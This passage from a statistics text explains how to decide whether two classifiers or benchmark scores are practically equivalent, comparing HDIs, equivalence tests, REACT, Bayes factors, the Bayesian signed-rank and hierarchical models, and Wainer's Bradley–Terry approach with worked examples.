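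| Scale | 95% HDI | Region of practical equivalence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.542 to 0.800 | 0.47 to 0.53 | better than chance |
| Log-odds | starts just above the region | −0.12 to 0.12 | better than chance |
| Odds | 1.02 to 3.61 | 0.887 to 1.128 | undecided |

The interval for the odds, converted back to probabilities, runs from about 0.505 to 0.783. It leaves out some high accuracies that were in the first interval and adds some lower ones, a few of which lie inside the region of practical equivalence.

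### Why density depends on the scale

Density is probability per unit of the scale. Accuracies from 0.5 to 0.6 correspond to odds from 1 to 1.5, a stretch of half a unit, while accuracies from 0.8 to 0.9 correspond to odds from 4 to 9, a stretch of five units. If the posterior gave both ranges the same probability, they would have the same average density on the probability scale, but on the odds scale the lower range would be ten times as dense. With θ for the probability of success and γ for the odds, the conversion is

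$$p(\gamma)=p(\theta)\times\frac{1}{(1+\gamma)^2}$$

The last factor is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.09 at 70% and 0.01 at 90%. It contains no information about the hamster, but it changes which values have the highest density.

Changing the scale can change which values the HDI includes, but it doesn't change the probability of a given range. If the HDI lies entirely inside the region of practical equivalence on one scale, that region contains at least 95% of the posterior on every scale. As Etz and colleagues note, changing the scale can turn "equivalent" or "different" into "undecided", or the reverse, but it can never turn "equivalent" into "different".

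They recommend replacing the HDI with the equal-tailed interval, whose ends depend only on how much probability lies beyond them. For the hamster, this interval starts at a probability of about 0.537, or odds of about 1.16. Both values are just above the region, so the triplets would agree. The analyst can also skip the interval and report the probability that the true value lies inside the region, which is about 2% here.

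The remedy doesn't necessarily make a result more conclusive. Etz and colleagues reanalyse a trial of a programme to reduce cannabis use among Australian school students. After 36 months, the HDI for the odds ratio ran from 0.12 to 0.99, where 1 means no effect and the region runs from 0.9 to 1.1. The posterior probabilities were 92.9% below the region, 4.0% inside it and 3.1% above it. Etz and colleagues are "relatively confident" that the ratio is outside the region, but the probability on either side alone is below 95%. Because 3.1% of the posterior lies above 1.1, the equal-tailed interval must extend past 1.1, so it includes 1, which the HDI excludes.

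### Is the scale of a benchmark score arbitrary?

In a 2013 blog post, *decisions from posterior distributions*, Kruschke answered the general objection that a highest density interval depends on the scale used. He argued that researchers mostly choose scales because they are meaningful, and want to know which values are credible on that scale rather than on "a meaningless transformed scale". But he did not claim that either type of interval was the correct one. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) calls the dependence "a feature rather than a bug" in graphical summaries, since the posterior curve also changes shape with the scale.

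Percentage points are a meaningful scale for a company that earns $5 from each additional success, but that isn't a reason to use density. The company can convert its margin to any other scale without changing the probability that A's lead exceeds it. The company's expected profit depends on such probabilities, so Etz and colleagues are right in principle.

For score differences, however, the problem is usually negligible. Converting a difference from fractions to points, extra successes per million tasks, or dollars multiplies every value by the same number, so the HDI still covers the same differences. Only conversions that stretch some parts of the scale more than others can change which differences it covers.

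Switching from a score difference to an odds ratio changes the quantity being measured rather than converting it to another scale. Accuracies of 79% and 75% give an odds ratio of 1.25, while 95% and 91% give 1.88, although both pairs differ by 4 points. No single odds ratio therefore corresponds to a one-point margin. An analyst who switches between the two may get a different answer with any kind of interval, including an equal-tailed one.

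The effect of the scale also shrinks quickly as items are added. For the hamster, switching from probability to odds lowers the two ends of the HDI by 3.7 and 1.7 percentage points. With 3,200 correct answers out of 4,700, the same switch would move each end by about 0.03 points, in an interval about 2.7 points wide. On the small invented benchmark, the HDI and the equal-tailed interval differ by a hundredth of a point, which could change the verdict only if the margin fell in that gap.

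The choice of interval matters more on very small benchmarks, for accuracies near 100%, and for ratios, such as one system's error rate divided by another's. The equal-tailed interval also has a drawback, because it excludes the most credible value when a system gets every item right. Using the probability inside the region avoids both problems.

### Equivalence tests use a confidence interval

An analyst can also compare a margin with an ordinary confidence interval, which requires no prior. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). Its null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least the margin, rather than that they perform equally, so the analyst needs evidence to conclude that they are equivalent.

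On the large invented benchmark, A leads by 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.22, and the margin is 1 point. The analyst first supposes that A's true lead is 1 point. The observed lead is 1.79 standard errors below that, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.037. The analyst then supposes that B truly leads by 1 point. The observed result is more than 7 standard errors away from that, so the p-value is nearly zero. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the analyst declares the systems equivalent.

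The same test can be read from a 90% confidence interval, which here runs from 0.23 to 0.97 points and lies inside the region. Lakens (2017) explains that a test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate, so the interval leaves out 5% at each end. The error rates don't add up to 10%, because the true difference can't be both above the region's upper limit and below its lower limit. The interval has to leave out equal shares at the two ends, and Izbicki and colleagues warn that not every 90% interval keeps the error rate at 5%.

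Testing for non-inferiority requires only one of the two tests. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) develops this test for comparing a candidate model with a reference model on the same data. It subtracts the reference's score from the candidate's, and the candidate passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the difference is above the negative of the margin. With B as the candidate and A as the reference on the large benchmark, the difference is −0.6 points and the interval starts at −0.97, so B is non-inferior with a margin of 1 point but not with a margin of 0.8.

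Hong and colleagues focus mainly on data that come in groups, such as several images of the same patient. Their method adds up the deviations within each group before calculating the variance, so that ten similar images of one patient don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. It works for accuracy and other measures such as the F1 score.

### REACT and its three verdicts

The two one-sided tests can establish equivalence, but when they fail to, A may be practically better or the data may be too sparse. Izbicki and colleagues address this with REACT, a procedure that compares a 95% confidence interval with the region and has the same three possible outcomes as the HDI rule. The HDI rule is a special case of REACT that uses the HDI as the interval.

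With a 95% confidence interval, REACT has at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting equivalence and at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Either error requires the whole interval to lie on the wrong side of the margin. This can happen only if the interval excludes the true difference, which a 95% interval does at most 5% of the time.

Izbicki and colleagues apply the three-way rule to a questionnaire used to assess dementia. They set the margin so that two groups count as practically different only if the questionnaire could tell their members apart with at least 80% accuracy. With few patients, all three comparisons between groups were undecided. With the full sample, people with Alzheimer's disease were practically different from healthy controls, and people with mild impairment were equivalent to the controls. The comparison between Alzheimer's disease and mild impairment remained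 undecided.

Here is how the procedures judge the large benchmark with a 1-point margin:

| Procedure | Interval for A's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-sided tests at 5% | 0.23 to 0.97 | equivalent |
| Non-inferiority of B at 5% | up to 0.97 | B is non-inferior |
| REACT with a 95% confidence interval | 0.16 to 1.04 | undecided |
| HDI rule | 0.16 to 1.04 | undecided |

The verdicts differ only because the first two procedures allow a 5% chance of error at the nearer limit and the other two allow 2.5%. With a 90% interval in the last two rows, all four would give the same verdict.

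REACT also has a logical advantage over rules that add up posterior probability. On the large benchmark, the claims that A leads by at most 1 point and that A leads by at least 0.2 points each have a probability of 96.3%, so both pass a 95% threshold. The combined claim that A leads by 0.2 to 1 point has a probability of only 92.6% and fails. REACT can't produce this inconsistency, because an interval that satisfies two claims separately also satisfies them together. Here the interval from 0.16 to 1.04 points satisfies neither claim.

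This inconsistency is harmless for a company that needs one answer to one question, since two claims that are each fairly safe are riskier in combination. It is more troublesome in a research field that records verdicts as established facts and reasons from them. An analyst who wants verdicts that are consistent across both scales and claims can use REACT with an equal-tailed interval.

### The same numbers with different meanings

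The one-sided p-value of 0.037 on the large benchmark matches the 3.7% posterior probability that A's true lead exceeds 1 point, because the two calculations are nearly the same with a flat prior and many items. The p-value is not a probability about the true lead, though. It is the probability of observing a lead this small or smaller if the true lead were 1 point.

In Lakens's example using random numbers, the two intervals are nearly the same: the 95% HDI runs from −0.10 to 0.42 and the 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.41. The two approaches also need similar amounts of data. With 100 people per group and a region of ±0.5 standard deviations, the HDI rule had about an 88% chance of correctly finding equivalence. Two one-sided tests at the 2.5% level also needed 100 people per group. The formula for the tests took a fraction of a second to compute, while 1,000 simulations of the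 HDI rule took more than an hour.

The p-value and the posterior probability differ when the prior is informative. On the small benchmark with a 2-point margin, the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that A's lead is no more than 2 points is 0.045, and the posterior probability under the flat prior is 4.6%. With the sceptic's prior, the posterior probability rises to about 17%, but the p-value stays at 0.045 because it doesn't involve a prior. It makes sense to use the sceptic's prior if it rests on good evidence from earlier comparisons, since leaving it out would waste that information. Otherwise, the confidence interval avoids an unnecessary argument about the prior.

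The two intervals also differ when an analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first favourable verdict. The confidence interval then needs an adjustment to keep its error rate, while the posterior keeps its meaning without one. But Lakens points out that Bayesian methods don't directly control error rates, and that the rate of false findings can rise well above 5% in such cases.

### Bayes factors for a region

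The two hypotheses that a Bayes factor compares here are that the true difference lies inside the region of practical equivalence and that it lies outside. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, prove that the factor follows directly from the probability of the region before and after the data. In favour of equivalence, it is

$$\text{Bayes factor}=\frac{P(\text{inside}\mid\text{data})\,/\,P(\text{outside}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{inside})\,/\,P(\text{outside})}$$

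The fraction is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. An analyst with posterior draws can estimate it without specialised software by counting the draws inside and outside the region to get the posterior odds, doing the same for the prior, and dividing the first odds by the second.

The formula also explains why the Bayes factor is more sensitive to the prior than the posterior probability is. Here are both measures for the large benchmark with a 1-point margin:

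| Prior | Probability inside the region before the data | After the data | Bayes factor for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the four outcomes | 3.0% | 96.3% | about 850 |
| Sceptic's | 38.3% | 96.7% | about 47 |

The two analysts end up with almost the same belief, but the first had to change theirs far more, because the flat prior covers differences of up to 100 points in either direction and so gives the region hardly any probability to start with. Liao and colleagues describe how, in general, widening the prior raises the Bayes factor in favour of the region but lowers the region's prior probability, and the two effects largely cancel in the posterior.

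On a small benchmark, the same effect can make a Bayes factor seem to support equivalence when the data support very little. On the 50-item benchmark with a 2-point margin, the flat prior gives the region a probability of about 6%, and the data raise it to about 22%. The Bayes factor for equivalence is between 4 and 5, above the common threshold of 3. Yet the true difference is still more likely to be outside the region, and the HDI runs from −8 to 15 points. A company choosing between A and B needs the posterior probability, because its decision depends on how likely a large difference is now, rather than on how much the data changed that probability.

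Liao and colleagues also prefer reporting the posterior probability to applying the HDI rule, because the rule can return "undecided" in two different situations. Equivalence may be nearly certain, as on the large benchmark with a 1-point margin, or the posterior may be spread over both sides of the region, as on the 50-item benchmark.

### Which method is best at detecting equivalence?

In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Linde and colleagues used simulations to compare the three main methods: the two one-sided tests procedure at the 5% level, the HDI rule with a 95% interval, and Bayes factors with thresholds of 3 and 10. They recommended the Bayes factor because the other two methods could seldom detect equivalence in small samples.

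Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, reply that the comparison was unfair. A method that declares equivalence more readily will find more true equivalences but also declare more false ones. With a narrow region and one common prior, the Bayes factor in Linde and colleagues' simulations had a false positive rate above 60% at both thresholds, while the HDI rule's rate is usually well below 5%.

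Campbell and Gustafson therefore repeated the simulations with the methods adjusted to have the same error rate. For each sample size and margin, they set the Bayes factor's threshold and the HDI's percentage so that each method declared equivalence exactly 5% of the time when the true difference equaled the margin. They then simulated 25,000 datasets in each of 1,836 scenarios, with 50 to 500 people per group.

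After this adjustment, the Bayes factor and the HDI rule had almost identical chances of detecting equivalence in every scenario, whatever the prior's width. They also matched a less familiar frequentist test, the most powerful one available. The two one-sided tests did worse in small samples with narrow regions. The settings needed to reach 5% ranged from 34% to 94% for the HDI's percentage and from 4 to 196 for the Bayes factor's threshold.

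The more powerful frequentist test has a weakness that the comparison of error rates does not show. It declares equivalence whenever the observed difference is close enough to zero, however imprecise the data are. With a standard error of 5.6 points and a margin of 2, it declares equivalence if the observed difference is within about 0.4 points of zero. This happens 5.0% of the time when the true difference is 2 points and 5.3% of the time when it is zero, so the result provides almost no evidence either way. Two one-sided tests, REACT and the HDI rule would not declare equivalence here, because their intervals would be far wider than the region.

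Campbell and Gustafson conclude that the choice should depend on what the analyst wants to guarantee. A frequentist test limits the rate of false findings, whatever the true difference is. A Bayes factor with a suitable threshold minimises the average loss over many comparisons whose true differences follow the prior. For example, the threshold should be 1 if both hypotheses are equally probable beforehand and both mistakes are equally bad. A frequentist keeps the same error rate whether the benchmark has 100 items or 10,000, while the error rate of a Bayesian rule changes with the number of items.

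Linde and colleagues answered in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results "have little bearing" on how people use the methods. Their objection is reasonable, since few researchers would use a 34% HDI or a Bayes factor threshold of 196. With the usual settings, the methods do lead to different conclusions from the same data. But this is because they require different amounts of evidence, so it doesn't show that the Bayes factor makes better use of a small sample.

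The simulations compared the averages of two separate groups with normally distributed measurements, and Campbell and Gustafson only suspect that the result extends to other kinds of data. The same conclusion is likely to hold for paired benchmark results with a thousand items or more, because the confidence interval closely matches the flat-prior posterior. An author who prefers a Bayes factor can make it comparable with the other methods by simulating benchmarks on which the true difference equals the margin and reporting how often the Bayes factor meets the chosen threshold for equivalence.

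## What did a margin change when classifiers were compared across many datasets?

The 2017 study by Benavoli and colleagues applied a one-point margin to 540 comparisons of real classifiers, enough to count how often the margin changed a conclusion. The study used five classifiers: naive Bayes; two refinements of it, AODE and hidden naive Bayes; the decision tree J48; and a "grafted" version of J48 that adds branches to a finished tree. It compared each of the ten possible pairs on 54 datasets. Ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation gave 100 accuracy differences per comparison.

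The comparisons are between methods of training a classifier, not between two trained classifiers. Corani and colleagues define the true difference on a dataset as the average difference in score if one repeatedly drew new training data of the same size, trained a classifier with each method, and scored both on a large test set.

### Why 100 results are worth far fewer

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so an unusual batch of examples in one part affects nine of the ten results. An ordinary t-test doesn't account for this correlation between the results, so it finds too many significant differences.

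Correcting for this requires the correlation between results, ρ, and the results themselves can't supply it. Nadeau and Bengio proved in 2003 that no unbiased estimator of ρ exists. As an approximation, they proposed the share of the data in each test set, which is 1/10 here. With this value and an uninformative prior, the posterior of the true mean difference μ is a Student distribution, a bell curve with slightly thicker tails than the normal:

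$$\mu\mid\text{data}\;\sim\;\text{Student}_{\,n-1}\!\left(\bar{x},\ \left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\hat{\sigma}^2\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of results, x̄ their average and σ̂ their standard deviation. The second term in the brackets is the correction. Without it, the formula would give the usual squared standard error, σ̂²/*n*.

On the anneal dataset, AODE leads naive Bayes by an average of 1.94 points, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points across the 100 differences. Without the correction, the standard error would be 0.16 points and the 95% HDI would run from 1.6 to 2.3, entirely above the one-point margin. With it, the standard error is 0.55 points and the HDI runs from about 0.8 to 3.0, which crosses the margin, so the HDI rule returns "undecided". The probability that AODE's lead exceeds one point is about 95.4%, just enough for Benavoli and colleagues' probability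 rule to favor AODE.

That conclusion depends heavily on the value of ρ, which nobody can check. The probability would be 99% if ρ were 0.05 and about 88% if ρ were 0.2.

### The 540 verdicts

Benavoli and colleagues ran the significance test and the probability rule on every comparison:

| Significance test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
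| Significant | 142 | 6 | 51 | 199 |
| Not significant | 0 | 74 | 267 | 341 |
| Total | 142 | 80 | 318 | 540 |

The margin rarely reversed a significant result. Of the 199 significant differences, only 6 were practically equivalent under the margin, while 51 became undecided because too much of the posterior lay within one point of zero. The margin was more useful for the non-significant results, 74 of which were judged practically equivalent instead of being left without a conclusion.

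Benavoli and colleagues point out that the margin led to more verdicts than the significance test did, 222 against 199. But this is due to one pair of classifiers, J48 and its grafted version, which are nearly the same program and supply 42 of the 80 findings of equivalence. For the other nine pairs, whose classifiers really differ in design, the margin made the analysis more cautious. The probability rule reached 179 verdicts on those pairs, while the test found 195 significant differences.

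The margin caused these changes, not the Bayesian statistics. With the prior used here, the posterior is numerically the same distribution that the significance test uses. One-sided tests against the margin, as in the equivalence tests described earlier, would have given almost the same counts.

### From 54 datasets to the next one

Choosing a classifier for new data takes more than verdicts on the 54 individual datasets. The analyst has to treat those datasets as a sample from a wider population, just as benchmark items are treated as a sample from a wider population of questions. This is again an idealisation, because the 54 came from a public collection that wasn't a random sample.

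The Bayesian signed-rank test is the simpler of the two methods that Benavoli and colleagues offer. It starts from the average difference on each dataset and works as follows:

1. Add one imaginary dataset with a difference of zero, which serves as the prior. It counts for half as much as a real dataset.
2. Give every dataset a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1. This imitates the uncertainty about how common each kind of dataset is in the population.
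3. Take every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, and average their two differences.
4. Sort the pairs by whether this average is above, inside or below the region of practical equivalence, and add up the products of their weights. This gives three shares that total 100%.
5. Note which of the three shares is the largest.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times (150,000 in the study) and report how often each outcome came first.

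In symbols, with *z* for the differences, *w* for the weights and *r* for the margin, the share in favour of the first classifier is

$$\theta_{\text{first}}=\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,w_j\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{z_i+z_j}{2}>r\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging in pairs gives some influence to the size of a difference, because a large lead on one dataset can outweigh a small deficit on another. A simpler variant, the Bayesian sign test, skips the pairing and sorts the datasets one by one. For naive Bayes against J48, baycomp's *Classes with tests* gives 0.76 in favour of J48 from the signed-rank test and 0.60 from the sign test.

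### What the reported figures mean

For naive Bayes and AODE, the signed-rank test returned 0.00, 0.10 and 0.90, and Benavoli and colleagues conclude "with probability 90%" that AODE is practically better. It would be easy to take this as a 90% probability that AODE's average lead exceeds one point, or that AODE will win by more than a point on the next dataset. It is neither. The table of average differences in the study makes it possible to work out what lies behind the figure:

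| | AODE ahead by more than 1 point | Within 1 point | Naive Bayes ahead by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 24 of 54 | 27 of 54 | 3 of 54 |
| Pairs of datasets, equally weighted | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| Draws in which this outcome is the likeliest | 90% | 10% | 0% |

AODE led by more than a point on fewer than half of the datasets, but its share of the pairs is higher because some of its leads are very large, up to 16.9 points. That share varies around 58% as the weights change from draw to draw, and it is the largest of the three shares in nine draws out of ten. The 90% is therefore the posterior probability that a practical lead for AODE is the most common outcome.

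The 54 averages have a mean of 1.9 points in AODE's favour and a standard error of about 0.45, so the probability that AODE's mean lead exceeds the one-point margin is roughly 97%. The probability that it leads by more than one point on a single new dataset is closer to 44%, the observed share. This second probability matters most to a user with one dataset to classify, but the method does not report it.

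Counting only the most likely outcome in each draw can make a modest preference look like certainty. If every draw assigned probabilities of 40% to the first classifier, 35% to equivalence and 25% to the second classifier, the reported figures would be 100%, 0% and 0%.

The baycomp software makes this harder to notice because it returns three numbers that add up to 1 whether it compares classifiers on one dataset or many. For many datasets, its source code finds the largest value in each draw and counts the winners. For a single dataset, it computes the numbers directly from the Student distribution, so they are the probabilities that the mean difference lies above, inside or below the region.

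### The hierarchical model

The signed-rank test takes each dataset's average at face value, whether its standard error is a tenth of a point or five points. The hierarchical model, which Corani and colleagues developed, uses all 100 results from every dataset and has two levels:

$$\mathbf{x}_i\sim\text{Normal}(\delta_i,\ \Sigma_i),\qquad \delta_i\sim\text{Student}_{\nu}(\delta_0,\ \sigma_0)$$

At the first level, the results **x** on dataset *i* vary around that dataset's true difference δᵢ. The matrix Σᵢ contains the dataset's variance and the correlation of 1/10. At the second level, the true differences vary across datasets around a common centre δ₀, with spread σ₀. The parameter ν sets how often a dataset's true difference may lie far from the rest.

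Because the datasets share a second level, each one's estimate draws on all the others. In a simplified version of the model, the estimate for a dataset is

$$\hat{\delta}_i=w\,\bar{x}_i+(1-w)\,\bar{x},\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where x̄ᵢ is the average on that dataset, x̄ the average over all datasets, and σₙ the standard error on one dataset. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose that true differences vary between datasets by about 1 point and average 1 point, and that one dataset shows a difference of 5 points. If its standard error is 2 points, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to 1.8 points. If its standard error is 0.5 points, *w* is 0.8 and the estimate is 4.2.

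Corani and colleagues proved that shrinkage reduces the average squared error even when the results are correlated. They also tested it on simulated datasets whose true differences clustered around 0.5 and 2 points, a pattern that the model's second level cannot reproduce. With 50 datasets, shrinkage still reduced the typical error of an estimate to 1.1 points, from 1.9 for the plain averages.

To predict the outcome on a new dataset, the analyst draws values of δ₀, σ₀ and ν from the posterior. These values define a probability curve for the true difference on that dataset, and the areas under the curve above, inside and below the region give the probabilities of three outcomes. The most probable outcome gets a point, and the analyst repeats this about 4,000 times. Corani and colleagues give an example of three draws in which the probability of equivalence is 0.90, 0.67 and 0. Equivalence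 is the most probable outcome in two of the three draws, so it would score 67%, although its average probability is only 52%.

### Where the two methods disagree

The table gives the results for seven of the ten pairs. The other three compare the grafted tree with the other classifiers, and their results closely match those for J48. The figures in each cell are the shares of draws in which the most likely outcome was a practical lead for the first classifier, equivalence, or a practical lead for the second.

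| Comparison | p-value, ordinary signed-rank test | Bayesian signed-rank test | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 0.000001 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.28 / 0.72 |
| Naive Bayes, hidden naive Bayes | 0.001 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.23 / 0.00 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.01 / 0.79 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.00 / 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
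| AODE, J48 | 0.077 | 0.91 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.46 / 0.51 / 0.03 |
| Hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.067 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 |
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |

The last row is the clearest case for using a margin. The grafted tree beats the plain one on most datasets, so the ordinary test finds a highly significant difference, but nearly all of the leads are tiny. Corani and colleagues report that the two trees are still judged equivalent even if the margin is half a point.

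The comparison of AODE with J48 is much less settled. Under the signed-rank test, a practical lead for AODE is the most likely outcome in 91% of draws. Under the hierarchical model, that lead is the most likely outcome in 46% of draws, and practical equivalence is in 51%. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such disagreements to noise in the cross-validation results. The signed-rank test treats all the spread among the 54 averages as real variation between datasets. The hierarchical model treats part of it as noise and pulls the uncertain averages towards the centre, so more of the predicted differences fall inside the region of practical equivalence.

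Counting only the most likely outcome probably exaggerates the gap. If the probability for AODE fell from 45% to 41% and the probability for equivalence rose from 40% to 43%, a user would hardly notice, but equivalence would be counted instead of AODE. Neither method reaches the usual 95% threshold for this pair, so both leave the comparison undecided.

For hidden naive Bayes and J48, the verdict depends on the method. The ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the Bayesian signed-rank test finds hidden naive Bayes practically better, even with a margin. The margin has almost no effect here because a Bayesian classifier and a decision tree often differ by several points in one direction or the other, so equivalence is rarely the most common outcome, however close the two are on average. The hierarchical model gives a probability of 0.91, which is too low for a verdict.

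Both methods also depend somewhat on their priors. Moving the signed-rank test's imaginary dataset from zero to an extreme lead for either classifier changes most probabilities by only a few hundredths. But for hidden naive Bayes against the grafted tree, the probability ranges from 0.944 to 0.961, which crosses the threshold. The hierarchical model is sensitive mainly to the prior on ν. Corani and colleagues obtained 0.87 for hidden naive Bayes over J48 with their own flexible prior and 0.95 with a simpler published one. baycomp's default prior on ν differs from those in both papers, so an analyst whose result is near the threshold should try more than one prior.

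Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model because it uses all the available information. But it took about three minutes per comparison on an ordinary computer, while the signed-rank test took less than a second, so they suggest the signed-rank test for people who run hundreds of tests.

### Does the hierarchical model reach the right verdicts?

Real datasets can't answer this, because nobody knows the true differences. Corani and colleagues therefore simulated pairs of classifiers with known differences and compared the model with the ordinary signed-rank test, 500 times per setting. The results for 50 datasets were:

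| True typical difference | Ordinary test finds a difference | Hierarchical model finds equivalence | Hierarchical model finds a practical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | about 5% | about 70% | never |
| 0.5 points | about 25% | about 40% | never |

With more datasets, the ordinary test became more likely to detect the trivial half-point difference, and the hierarchical model became more likely to indicate equivalence. But the hierarchical model was noticeably less likely than the ordinary test to detect a practical difference when the true difference was 1.5 points, just outside the region of practical equivalence. Above 2 points, the two performed about equally well.

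These simulations drew the true differences from a bell-shaped distribution of the kind the model assumes. A harder test used 54 artificial settings with varying amounts of data and noise, in which a linear classifier beat a decision tree by 2 points on average and by more than the margin in 65% of settings. Each of 200 trials gave the two methods 36 of these settings. Each method detected the linear classifier's advantage in only about 28% of trials and usually left the comparison undecided.

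In many of the other trials, the model's probabilities still favoured the linear classifier, which was the right answer. Its odds against each alternative were more than 20 to 1 in 11% of all trials, though its probability stayed below 95%, and more than 3 to 1 in another 33%. The probabilities wrongly favoured equivalence in 2% of all trials.

### Counting wins instead of points

Wainer's method drops the differences in accuracy altogether and counts on how many datasets each algorithm beat each other one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players. Each algorithm *i* has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that it beats algorithm *j* on a dataset is

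$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

In Wainer's Bayesian version, the algorithms' strengths come from a shared normal distribution centred on zero, whose width the model also estimates. Each set of strengths drawn from the posterior gives a probability that one algorithm beats the other. Two algorithms are practically equivalent if this probability is between 0.45 and 0.55 in at least 95% of the draws.

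The model estimates each algorithm's strength from its results against all opponents. In Wainer's main example, with five classifiers and 20 datasets, LightGBM beat XGBoost on nine datasets, lost on eight and tied on three. XGBoost's estimated strength is still very slightly higher, giving it a 51% chance of winning, because it did better than LightGBM against the other three classifiers. Only 49% of the posterior samples for this pair fall inside the region of practical equivalence, and no pair in the example qualifies as equivalent. With 16 classifiers and 132 datasets, some pairs did qualify, including eight for which a standard rank test had found no significant difference.

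Wainer's rule, which he calls the "local ROPE", counts very small wins as ties. A difference on one dataset is a win only if it exceeds 0.4 times the standard deviation of the scores across the cross-validation folds. In the earlier example of two gradient-boosted classifiers, LightGBM's lead over XGBoost on the four folds was 1.6, −1.6, 2.2 and −1.9 points. The average difference of 0.1 points is below the threshold of about 1 point, so the result is a tie.

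Wainer derives the 0.4 from a statistical power calculation. Detecting an effect of that size with a 30% risk each of a false positive and a false negative would take at least 30 results per algorithm, but cross-validation usually provides 3 to 10. For ten runs of ten folds, he suggests 0.2. The threshold scales with the noise in the scores, so it can be only a few hundredths of a point on a dataset where they are very stable.

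### What is lost with the size of the differences

If A beats B by 0.2 points on 11 datasets and loses by 10 points on nine, a count of wins favours A, although B is ahead by 4.4 points on average. In a less extreme, real example from the 2017 study, the grafted tree beats plain J48 on most datasets, so a count of wins would favour it unless the local ROPE turned enough of the wins into ties. With a margin in points, the two trees are equivalent. Similarly, AODE beats naive Bayes on 44 of 54 datasets and loses on eight, but half of the 54 differences are no larger than a point.

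Wainer found a low correlation between the output of his model and that of the Bayesian signed-rank test, and writes that he doesn't know how to interpret the disagreement. It surely arises partly because his model concerns how often an algorithm wins, while the signed-rank test takes account of how much it wins by.

A single scale of strength also can't represent every pattern of wins. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which compares optimisation algorithms, describes three algorithms that beat each other in a circle, each winning two-thirds of its contests with the next. A Bradley–Terry model fits this pattern best by rating all three the same, which gives each algorithm a 50% chance in every contest. Under Wainer's rule, with enough data, all three would then be practically equivalent, even though one algorithm in each pair wins twice as often as the other.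 But when a single scale does fit, the model needs less data, because for twelve algorithms it estimates 11 strengths instead of 66 winning probabilities.

The same paper points out that the usual way of counting treats the ten pairwise results from five scores on one dataset as independent, which makes the posterior narrower than the data warrant. This may explain why, to Wainer's surprise, the model became more certain about the same pairs when he analysed 16 algorithms together instead of three.

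Wainer also checked the model's intervals against new datasets. For five algorithms and 20 datasets, the 90% intervals contained the observed share of wins on ten new datasets only 39% to 44% of the time, and he concludes that the model is overconfident. It may well be, but this check greatly overstates by how much. If the true chance of winning is 70%, the share of wins in ten datasets has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is more than half the width of a typical interval. Even a perfect interval for the true chance would therefore contain the observed share only about half the time.

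### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regularly use the signed-rank test. Peña and Herbold applied it to language models. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), a study of features inside language models, used Autorank's Bayesian comparison with a region of ±0.01 and a 95% threshold. *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025) compared search algorithms on 29 test functions with a margin of 10 units of the function's value. A fixed margin is meaningful only if a difference of 10 units matters equally on all 29 functions.

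According to baycomp's *Shortcut functions*, baycomp compares classifiers across several datasets with the signed-rank test when given one average per dataset, and with the hierarchical model when given the individual cross-validation scores. Most published tables contain only averages, so the simpler signed-rank test is easier to apply.

A newer package, evaluma, runs baycomp's signed-rank test on whole benchmarks. Its tutorial, *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective*, explains a result of 0.95 with a one-point margin as a 95% probability that A beats B by more than a point, which is the misreading described above. In one example with simulated scores on ten datasets, two models are 1.1 points apart on average and the output is 0.38, 0.02 and 0.60. The 0.02 is low because the scores vary so much between datasets that a difference of less than a point is hardly ever the most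 common outcome. It does not mean that the models' true averages are almost certainly more than a point apart.

The tutorial also compares 13 pretrained image models with an older one, ResNet-50, on 19 tasks that use satellite and aerial images. For eight of the 13, a lead of more than one point on the tutorial's normalised scale was the most likely outcome in over 95% of draws, but the chance of such a lead on the next task could be much lower than 95%.

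*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) used Wainer's model to compare models that turn molecules into lists of numbers. It counts a difference of at most 1% in AUC as a tie and widens the region of practical equivalence from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, which makes false claims of superiority rarer and equivalence easier to declare. At 0.65, one model wins almost twice as often as the other, and many users would want to know about that difference.

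According to the paper, two models can each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. If A has a 65% chance of beating B, and B has a 65% chance of beating C, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 78% chance of beating C. Using a table of pairwise verdicts to form groups of interchangeable models therefore requires checking every pair within each group.

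## How much data does the claim need, and what if many systems are compared?

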